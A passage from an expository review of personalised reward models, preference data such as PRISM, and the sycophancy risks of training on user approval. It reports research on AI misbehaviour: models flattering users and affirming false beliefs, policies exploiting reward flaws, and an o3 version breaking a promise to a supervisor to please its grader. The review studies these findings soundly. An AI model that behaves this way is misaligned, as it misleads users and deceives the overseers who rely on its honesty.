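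Each rubric in this benchmark describes what one person wants from one answer. Mina's wish for short answers applies to all her questions and is much easier to infer from her history. The failure of raw profiles here is therefore more a reason to doubt them for hard inferences than for lasting style preferences.

### Reasoning about the user before scoring

The planner describes a user's needs in words before the answers are scored. A reward model can also do both steps itself, by writing an analysis of the user and then scoring the answers.

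In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this to writing style. Their model takes a sample of someone's writing and two new texts, reasons about the style, and scores how well each text matches it. They first trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate analyses by a model ten times larger, keeping only analyses that led to the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the model scored the right text higher, 0 if it didn't, and −1 if its output was in the wrong format. The table shows accuracy (%) for authors who weren't in the training data.

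| Model | News articles | Emails and essays | New genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Imitation only | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 |
| Both (PersRM-R1) | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-R1 7B, trained to reason about general quality | 89.8 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.7 |

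RM-R1 was not trained on personal style, yet it scored only three to six points below PersRM-R1, so most of PersRM-R1's gain over the untrained Qwen model may come from learning to reason about answers in general. The tests also covered only five authors in the first two columns and three in the last. Matching someone's style isn't the same as knowing what they like to read, since Mina may write long emails and still want short answers.

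*P-GenRM* is closer to the problem of personalising chatbot answers. The model reads three of a user's past choices and the new question, writes a persona and a set of weighted criteria, and scores each answer against them. It writes new criteria for each question, so they can differ between a request for music and a question about moral responsibility. Training begins with imitating analyses by OpenAI's o3, followed by reinforcement learning and then a second round of reinforcement learning with a growing share of difficult comparisons.

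On the Chatbot Arena data, the 8B version of P-GenRM predicted 72.7% of choices, 5.5 points more than the pooled reward model and about three more than the reward model with a written persona. On PRISM it predicted 65.3%, only two points more than the pooled model. Nearly all the gain from training on PRISM came from reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, accuracy was 57.1%, slightly lower than the original Llama model achieved with prompting.

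The researchers raised accuracy further, to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM, by having the model write 16 separate analyses of the user, adding eight based on the histories of similar users, and combining the scores. A variation that relied on the similar users alone gives a rough check on whether the model uses a person's own history. Its accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena also rose with the number of past choices per user used in training, from 59.8% with one to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, but a fourth choice brought no further gain.

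P-GenRM evidently draws on the individual's history. But like the *APeB* test, these checks change the content of the history along with the choices, and neither P-GenRM nor PersRM-R1 has had a reversal test. Writing out criteria should help, because the model has to state what the user likes before it scores anything, and a developer can read the criteria to see whether they fit the labels. *P-Check* (Seo, 2026) similarly has a model write a checklist for the user before judging, and reports better answers as well as better predictions.

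### Training a policy on a weak reward model

A reward model's errors matter more once a policy trains on its scores, and *Personalized RewardBench* shows how harmful they can be. The researchers tried to improve the answers of a small policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B, using six general reward models, which had no information about the user. They either picked the best of 16 answers or trained the policy with PPO. A larger language model then scored the results against each user's true rubric. The original policy averaged 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1.

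| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark (%) | Score, best of 16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8 | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Every reward model improved the answers when it was used to pick one of 16. After PPO, two of the six policies were worse than the starting policy. The policy trained with Skywork 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions. These runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policies could exploit flaws in the rewards. Best-of-16 sampling limits this exploitation because every answer comes from the original policy.

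The reward model with the lowest accuracy produced nearly the best policy. The judge checks how many of the user's points an answer covers, so a reward model that favours fuller answers might produce a good policy despite ranking pairs badly. Over six models, the benchmark's rank correlation with the PPO results was only 0.37, which could easily be chance. It still predicted policy performance better than two earlier datasets did, and the researchers present it as a good predictor.

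Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found a similar gap when reward models guide a policy during text generation. A reward model's accuracy was only weakly related to whether the guided policy favoured the user's preferred answers, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.31.

A better reward model can still produce a better policy. *P-GenRM* trained Llama 3.1 8B on its reward model's judgements and included the user's past choices in each policy's prompt. Three language-model judges rated how well the answers suited the user, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original 8B model averaged 2.95. Training raised this to 3.32 with DPO and 3.35 with GRPO, while a 70B Llama without this training averaged 3.16. The paper did not test a policy trained on a pooled reward model, so some of the gain may be in general quality.

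### Whether larger models read preferences better

The reversal test used models with half a billion and one billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Supporters of putting preferences in the input can reasonably argue that a larger model would connect the labels to the answers. In the PersRM-R1 tests, Qwen models with no additional training improved steadily with size, scoring 77.6% on news articles at 7B and 86.4% at 32B. In POPI's tests, DeepSeek-R1 also did better with raw comparisons than with a trained summary. Rezk and colleagues found that with a 7B policy, putting retrieved examples in the prompt beat the best personalised reward model by about three points on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with what the user had written.

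In the *P-GenRM* experiments, the larger Llama model didn't benefit more from seeing a user's past choices. Adding these choices to the prompt raised the accuracy of an untrained Llama 8B by 2.2 points on Chatbot Arena and 4.2 on PRISM, but that of the 70B model by only 1.6 and 3.1. Asking the models to write a persona and criteria first raised accuracy more. On PRISM, the 70B model improved from 54.0% to 61.6% and o3 from 56.3% to 63.9%. Larger models may therefore need to reason about a user's history before they benefit much from it.

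All of these models are much less capable than current frontier models, on which a reversal test would be simple to run. A frontier model that passed could still be too slow and expensive to score the huge number of answers that reinforcement learning requires. On the Chatbot Arena test set, o3 took 86 minutes to reason about the users and score the answers, while the 8B P-GenRM took 14 minutes and was more accurate.

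## Whether the results hold for real people

Mina and Tom are invented, and so are most of the users in the experiments described so far. Real people disagree less neatly than invented ones and don't always make the same choice twice, so a method that works well for invented users may do little for real people.

### Where the preferences come from

The simplest simulated users follow a rule, as in the P-RLHF and VPL experiments. The researchers know exactly what these users want, so they can check whether a method has learned it. The reversal test would be impossible without that knowledge. A method that can't learn such consistent preferences is unlikely to learn those of real people. But the researchers also decide how much the simulated users disagree, so a gain of 30 points with them doesn't show how large the gain would be in a real population.

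*PersonalLLM* (2024) simulates users by giving each one random weights on the scores of ten reward models. The researchers expected all ten models to score bad answers low but to rank the good answers differently. This method can easily produce any number of users with mixed tastes. However, the differences between reward models may not resemble the differences between people. Reward factorisation also assumes that each user's preferences are a weighted sum of shared scores, so methods like PReF may have an advantage with these users that they wouldn't have with others.

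Role-played users can be based on descriptions of real people, which makes their tastes more lifelike, but their choices are still a language model's predictions.

Data on real people's choices comes mainly from PRISM and a few newer collections. Community Alignment has about 233,000 comparisons by people in five countries. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries, and includes about 18,000 examples each from India and Brazil. With real people, nobody knows the true preference behind a choice, and most participants make only a few choices.

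### What PRISM participants said and what they chose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of preference in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Before seeing any answers, each of the 1,500 participants wrote instructions for an ideal AI and described their own values. They also used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety.

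Most participants then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The models were told to stay within 50 words, so we can't tell from PRISM whether someone like Mina prefers one sentence to a full page.

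Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether the importance sliders predict the ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They matched each quality to something a program can measure in the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. Participants who cared more about a quality gave almost no extra credit for the matching feature. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, indistinguishable from zero.

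The average effect rose to 0.93 when they measured each quality by what other participants had thought of the model that wrote the answer. People who cared about creativity, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. The sliders therefore do contain information about people's tastes. Part of the problem was that most of the measured features barely matched people's impressions. The number of cautionary phrases, for example, hardly predicted how safe an answer seemed.

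Length mattered more than any other measured feature, although the survey never asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave less credit for length, even in later conversations. Participants' priorities among the surveyed qualities did not predict how much credit they gave for length. This favours concrete preference prompts like Mina's over general statements about valuing helpfulness.

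None of these additions helped much in predicting which of two answers a person would rate higher. A pooled model without personal information was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how much each addition changed that figure.

| Change to the pooled model | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Add importance sliders, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Add importance sliders, matched to others' opinions of the models | +0.02 |
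| Add demographic details and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add the person's own weights, learned from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Add the person's written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add nothing personal, but use a more flexible type of model | +1.11 |

On these figures, neither people's written preferences nor their choices between answers help much, and a developer would do better to improve the pooled model. But the same data show that people differ. The weight on length averaged 0.23 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers.

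Those people are hard to identify. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulated data in which people really did differ by the estimated amount gave correlations of 0.04 or less, so six conversations are too few for this method. This may also be why PLUS and other personalised methods gained so little on PRISM.

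### How often people agree with themselves

If Mina picks one answer today and the other next week, no method can predict both choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points.

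A perfect model could still be right more than 68% of the time. Suppose that on every comparison a person makes their usual choice with probability p. Two choices match if both are usual or both are unusual, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8

A model that always predicts the usual choice would then be right 80% of the time. But the 68% could also arise if people were completely consistent on 36% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Even a perfect model would then be right only 68% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy on these comparisons is therefore between 68% and 80%, ignoring ties. If the limit for PRISM is similar, the accuracies of 60% to 68% that most methods reach there are less disappointing than they look when compared with 100%.

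People are also inconsistent when the stakes are higher. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. When shown the same pair again, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients were hard to compare. By the formula above, a 20% rate corresponds to 68% agreement between any two attempts, the same as for the chatbot answers. Models trained on the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than those trained on the most stable.

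Some PRISM participants happened to rate nearly identical exchanges more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Among 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly identical exchanges, the researchers judged that in 25 the person had no real preference to report.

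They conclude that developers should check whether preferences exist before personalising a model to them. This is sensible, though the slider may exaggerate the problem. Participants rated each opening answer beside up to three others, so the same greeting could receive a lower score beside better answers even if the participant's preferences had not changed. Repeating a comparison between the same two answers avoids this difficulty.

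### Language models standing in for people

Many of the win rates reported so far come from a language model playing the user. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) compared such judges' choices with those of the people they were playing. Given a PRISM participant's profile, GPT-4 picked the participant's preferred answer 72.8% of the time.

Most of that accuracy had little to do with the profile. When the researchers cut the profile down to its least informative item, GPT-4 was still right in 723 of 995 cases, or 72.7%. It must have been choosing answers that most people would like. Although such a judge can tell good answers from bad ones, it can't show that a method suits one person rather than another.

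The profiles were part of the problem, since human readers did little better than GPT-4. On survey questions about social and political opinions, GPT-4 predicted 62.3% of people's answers from their profiles, while the majority vote of three human readers was right 63.3% of the time. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reported high certainty. It did so on 12% of PRISM cases and was right on 90.8% of them. Results also depend on which comparisons, profiles and models researchers use. In *Drift* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo predicted only about 57% of PRISM choices from participants' self-descriptions and stated preferences.

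For *PRISM-X*, a larger check, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in 2025 to talk to four unlabelled models and rank them. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, either by reading that person's conversations or by holding its own. The table shows how often GPT-4o's favourite model matched the person's, and roughly how many pairs of models it put in the same order as the person did, converted from the paper's rank correlations. The last row compares each person's ranking with the ratings they gave in the same sitting.

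| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite (%) | Pairs in the same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25 | 50 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32 | 56 |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40 | 61 |
| The person's own ratings | 69 | 79 |

GPT-4o did much better on averages over all users, where its scores for the four models correlated with people's at 0.98 or higher. But the version given people's conversations ranked the top two models in the opposite order from people. One of these models had learned from each user's own choices and the other from everyone's pooled choices, so the simulation was wrong about the comparison that matters for personalisation.

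GPT-4o's rankings also depended heavily on the order of the models in its input. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time. People ranked the first model best 24% of the time and the last 29%. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring any one model but leaves a lot of noise in the individual judgements.

A bias towards personalisation is harder to remove. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared two answers to their own past questions, one written with notes from their ChatGPT history and one without. When they had a clear preference, they chose the answer with the notes 45% of the time. A GPT-5.2 judge that could read the notes chose it 67% of the time, and the Skywork reward model chose it 81% of the time. Both would therefore have ranked the two kinds of answer in the opposite order to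 the users overall. The 72% win rate for PLUS summaries also came from an automatic judge, and in *Personalized Soups*, GPT-4 and the crowdworkers ranked different methods best.

### Profiles built from what people do

One response to the weakness of invented users is to base their profiles on real behaviour. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) started from two million posts on the social network Bluesky. A language model listed what each post suggested about its author, such as an interest in video games. It then removed repetitions and contradictions and condensed the rest into a short biography.

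The same model predicted how each of these people would respond to recommendations and questions. The researchers then trained five smaller models to imitate these predictions, using supervised learning without reinforcement learning. For comparison, they repeated the process with profiles that a language model had made up.

On open-ended questions, a language-model judge gave the five models an average of 6.9 out of 10 before training, 7.2 after training with made-up profiles and 7.6 after training with the real ones. The same model had written the biographies and the training answers, so it may have favoured answers like its own.

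The researchers also tested how well the models predicted which books real readers would like, a test that doesn't depend on a judge. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that penalises both missed likes and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. The average score, excluding one model that initially answered "no" to almost everything, was 0.43 before training, 0.56 after training with made-up profiles and 0.65 after training with real ones.

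Real behaviour therefore seems to be better training material than invented behaviour. However, the approach did not improve predictions of PRISM choices, which the researchers attribute to forcing the biographies into PRISM's fixed categories. The posts also came from strangers, so the experiment doesn't show whether Mina's own posts would help a model choose answers for her.

### Changes with topic and time

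A person's taste can vary from one conversation to the next. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's analysis, PRISM participants valued length in a response more on controversial subjects and when their own message was long, and they minded refusals less on controversial subjects. For most features, the weight participants gave the feature varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. A fixed summary or embedding of a person can't capture this, which is an argument for methods that write new criteria for each question.

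Stated preferences seem steadier. After two years, *PRISM-X* showed participants the instructions they had written for an ideal AI, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%. Seeing their own words may have encouraged people to agree. When given the chance, 47% edited the text, though mostly in small ways.

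*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback given straight after an answer may give too much weight to the answer's surface qualities and too little to its consequences. Mina can tell at once whether an answer about sleep is short, but she needs a week or two to find out whether the advice works. PRISM recorded only immediate judgements.

### A trial with four arms

*PRISM-X* is the closest existing test of prompting against training in which the users themselves judge the models. Each participant talked to four models on four subjects without knowing which model was which. The plain model was Llama 3.1 8B. The prompted model was an 8B or 70B Llama whose prompt contained the participant's demographic details and, in half the cases, a preference summary written by GPT-4o. The other two were trained versions of the 8B model. One was trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices,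 and the other with P-RLHF's method, using an embedding for each participant but no text about them. The table shows how often people preferred each model's first answer and how they rated the model on a 100-point scale after the whole conversation.

| Model | First answer preferred (%) | Rating compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.0 | – |
| User information in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 |
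| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Trained with user embeddings | 31.8 | +5.8 |

The trained model clearly beat both the plain model and the prompted one, but three quarters of the benefit of training came from choices pooled across people. Learning about the individual added about 1.5 points to the rating, and its advantage in the final rankings could have been due to chance.

The poor result for prompting is less conclusive. The prompted models wrote the shortest answers, and every extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6. After adjustment for length, prompting no longer did significantly worse than the plain model in people's choices and rankings. Ratings also depended on the prompt, averaging 52 when it gave only demographic details and 59, about level with the plain model, when it included a summary. The researchers warn that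 they used small models and hadn't optimised the prompts.

Newer models don't reliably benefit from information about the user either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that, under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer written using notes about them in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without them in 41.9%. When the prompt urged the model to use the notes wherever possible, those figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The notes helped Claude Opus 5 (48.1% against 36.5%) and hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro (30.7% against 59.5%). The researchers had picked questions where the notes changed the answer most, so the figures for everyday questions could differ. The notes also mixed facts about people's lives with inferred preferences, whereas Mina's line is a direct request.

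No study so far has had real users compare a combination of prompting and training with each method alone. *PRISM-X* had no combined model. P-RLHF's own test on PRISM included one, but GPT-4o judged the answers. In the test by Shenfeld and colleagues, volunteers preferred PReF's answers 67% of the time, but they never saw answers written from a preference prompt.

In a convincing trial, each participant would do a blind comparison of four versions of one strong model: one given the participant's written preferences, one trained on the participant's choices, one with both, and one with neither. All four should first have the same training on pooled choices. Otherwise, improvements that suit everyone, which made up most of the gain in *PRISM-X*, would be counted as effects of personalisation.

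Suppose the preference prompt alone raises the average rating by 4 points and the training alone raises it by 5. If using both raises it by 9, they provide different benefits. If using both raises it by only 5, the prompt adds nothing once the model has learned from the person's choices. Researchers can't distinguish these cases without testing the prompt and the training together.

The test questions should cover topics that are absent from the training choices. People in *PRISM-X* may have returned to their old subjects, in which case even the pooled model could have learned what they liked to hear about those subjects. The researchers partly guarded against this by adding conversations about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not included. The advantage of training held there too. Participants should also repeat some comparisons a few days later, to show how much any method could achieve,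 and judge some answers personalised for somebody else, to show how much of the benefit comes from tailoring answers to the individual.

Such a trial has to be large, because the effects are probably small. In *PRISM-X*, the gap between personal and pooled training in people's first choices amounts to a win rate of about 53%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that size requires about 2,500 independent head-to-head comparisons, and more if each participant contributes several. *PRISM-X* had 1,984 error-free trials. Its 530 participants earned £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total, so participant pay would not be the main obstacle to a larger study.

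## How far a model should follow one user's preferences

Mina's wish for short answers harms nobody. But suppose she also believes that a large glass of wine at bedtime improves her sleep. Alcohol makes people drowsy but disturbs their sleep later in the night, and a good answer would tell her that. If she tends to pick answers that agree with her, a system that predicts her choices well will learn to say the wine helps, which would raise its preference accuracy but make its advice worse.

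### Who should decide

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models are already personalised to the wrong people, the crowdworkers who supply preference feedback. There were typically fewer than 100 of them, mostly in the United States, and they followed the developer's guidelines on what counts as a good answer. In one project, five contractors produced half the data. The paper calls this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". On this view, a single standard is never neutral, because it imposes the tastes of whoever labelled the data, or of the majority among them, on everyone else.

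Letting users decide how a model responds would give them control over a tool they rely on. It would also help people whom the common standard serves badly, such as those who write in a dialect. Wedding advice would no longer default to a Western ceremony. Collecting more preference labels can't produce one standard that suits everyone, because people legitimately disagree about values.

The same paper describes risks as well as these benefits. Users can more easily become dependent on a more useful model, and a model that adapts to Mina's beliefs may confirm her mistakes. Across millions of users, that could leave groups of people with little shared understanding of the facts. A system with little data about Mina may also rely on assumptions about her age or country.

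Critics of training on approval put more weight on the confirmed mistakes. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for people's well-being, argues that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to confuse supporting a person with endorsing the person's beliefs. Affirmation scores well because raters judge an answer before any harm appears. The paper cites reports of frightened users whose chatbots kept affirming an increasingly detached account of reality. Relatives who later read the conversations said the supportive language had become part of the user's evidence for that account. Excessive agreement or flattery is called sycophancy.

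Both sides accept that Mina can choose the length of her answers, but they disagree about whether her choice between two answers shows which one is better for her. Those who would let her decide think it is paternalistic for a company to overrule her choice, while the critics think a choice made seconds after reading is a poor guide even to her own interests.

Kirk and colleagues propose a compromise in three tiers.

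| Who decides | What they decide | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The company that provides the model | Restrictions that nobody can lift, mostly set by law | Terrorist content, threats of violence |
| That company, or one that builds a product on the model | Optional restrictions and requirements | A house style, several viewpoints on contested topics |
| The user | Everything the other two leave open | Length, tone, sarcasm |

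No tier can undo a restriction set above it. Mina could have a sarcastic model, but not one that gives advice on making bombs. Kirk and colleagues admit that, apart from illegality, they have no principle for sorting restrictions into tiers. The wine question is hard to place because a false answer is legal but isn't a matter of style. Mina gets the truth only if a company has made accuracy a requirement. Kirk and colleagues also admit that anyone with the skill and computing power to run an open model can ignore the upper two tiers.

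A written limit also has to hold after training. Dong and colleagues found that fitting reward models to individual users caused safety and reasoning losses of up to 20%, and the models in *Personalized Soups* did not show the gain in general helpfulness that ordinary training brings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

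The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer about wine 1.0 point higher than an agreeable one, and the thumbs signal scores the agreeable one 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.5. Changing only the weights, to 0.5 each, puts the agreeable one ahead by 0.25.

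Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the feedback from users was positive. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

The episode is strong evidence against trusting approval, but weaker evidence about personalisation. OpenAI describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional signal for a model that everyone shared, and reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI proposed more personalisation as part of the remedy, to give users greater control. That could help if Mina uses the control to write "tell me when I'm wrong", but it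 could backfire if personalisation means learning from her ratings.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether people's choices favour agreement. They distinguished deserved agreement from inappropriate agreement, which validates a claim that should be corrected. The grader was a language model, which matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

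In a large set of comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, and the remaining pairs were ties. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest when the user was right. When the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment participants slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether people prefer agreement therefore depends on whom researchers ask and how.

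Even a weak preference for agreeable answers can produce a very agreeable policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising a fixed reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring ones. Leaving out ties, the crowdworkers' choices imply a reward gap of ln(35.5 / 24.9) = 0.35 in favour of the agreeable answer. If the answers differed in no other way and the starting model wrote both equally often, then by the formula for the ideal policy, training would give everyone the agreeable answer 67% of the time with β at 0.5 and 97% of the time with β at 0.1.

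A personalised reward would spread this effect unevenly. With β at 0.5, someone who picks the agreeable answer nine times out of ten would get it 99% of the time, while someone who picks it one time in ten would get it 1% of the time. Personal training would therefore protect people who like being corrected more than pooled training does. It would most expose those who like agreement most, because other users' choices would no longer moderate the answers they get.

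A model can still learn to agree with users inappropriately when a language model replaces the human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B under 20 such sets of instructions, and under 20 that rewarded the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original instructions and 36.9% under the opposite ones. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, whereas randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. The difference was small but still growing when training ended.

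### What profiles and memory do

A model can also become more agreeable without any training when its prompt contains information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular invented person. Putting that person's one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the cause was the match between profile and message. The effect shrank to 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation followed the profile.

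Those messages were a stress test, whereas Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models scenarios calling for personal advice, with and without each student's history. A language model judged whether the answers pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Adding a memory profile made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more sycophantic, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%, but had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. In a separate test, explanations of political topics moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views.

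*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found a more mixed pattern in nine models. Personalised answers generally contained more emotional validation, but personalised advice also challenged the user's framing of the problem more often. On forum posts whose writers were at fault, the models assigned blame about as often as they did without personalisation. In debates, personalised models abandoned their positions more easily.

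These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of profiles. Kelley and Riedl attached randomly chosen personas to each question, and the Meta study found that a profile unrelated to the message has little effect. Jain and colleagues drew their profiles from the students' own chats. The model's role may also matter. As an adviser, it can use facts about Mina to diagnose her problem, while as a debating partner it may use them to find common ground.

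Memory systems add another fault because they select what to record. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an invented user expresses a misconception in one conversation and the model later answers a question on the same subject. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history. Zep, MemOS and Mem0 are commercial systems that condense conversations into short notes.

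| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine (%) | Moral questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes by Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Notes by MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes by Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

The notes tended to keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions hardly depended on whether the assistant had supported or criticised the user's view, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. Accurate notes helped just as strongly, correcting 72% to 87% of wrong moral answers. For Mina, the note "believes wine helps her sleep" is harmful, but it could be useful with the assistant's explanation attached. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange, reduced sycophancy in Bensal and colleagues' tests.

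Other benchmarks include *PersistBench* (2026), which tests, among other things, whether a model defers to clearly mistaken users whose stored profiles claim expertise, and *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model goes along with a user's false account of what the model remembers. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) traces false answers to the entanglement of personal and factual information inside the model, and tries to correct it while the model is answering.

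### Pleasing the scorer instead of the user

A policy trained on a personalised reward model might learn to give answers Mina likes, or it might learn to get high scores from whatever rates its answers. The two look the same in training because the score is supposed to represent her preferences. They lead to different answers only where the score misrepresents those preferences.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate these aims in coding tasks. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that describe an automated grader as preferring one coding style and users as preferring the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did programming tasks that mentioned neither preference. The measure is

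gap = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p₁ is how often the model uses the style when it believes the grader likes it and users don't, and p₂ is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. Rates of 70% and 40% would give a gap of 1.25. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences more than users'.

The researchers applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little.

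In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were swapped. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

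The grader in these experiments checks code, and the "users" are programmers in general rather than one person. The models tested also lacked the safety training that released models receive. The results therefore don't show that a policy trained for Mina would follow her reward model when it conflicts with what she wants. But they are a reason to check, especially since Zhu and colleagues' policy already learned to raise its score by making a show of using the user's profile. The same method could test a personalised policy, by teaching it that its reward model rewards agreement but the user wants correction.

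### What a ranking of instructions can overrule

OpenAI publishes its rules for such conflicts in its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Neither users nor developers can change the small set of hard rules at the top, so the model should refuse a request for help with a bomb. Most other policies are defaults. For example, the model should generally mock a user who asks it to, despite a default against abuse. This arrangement closely resembles Kirk and colleagues' tiers.

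A user's direct request can change more of a model's behaviour than a preference inferred from the user's history. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), personalisation must not override anything above "guideline", the lowest level of authority.

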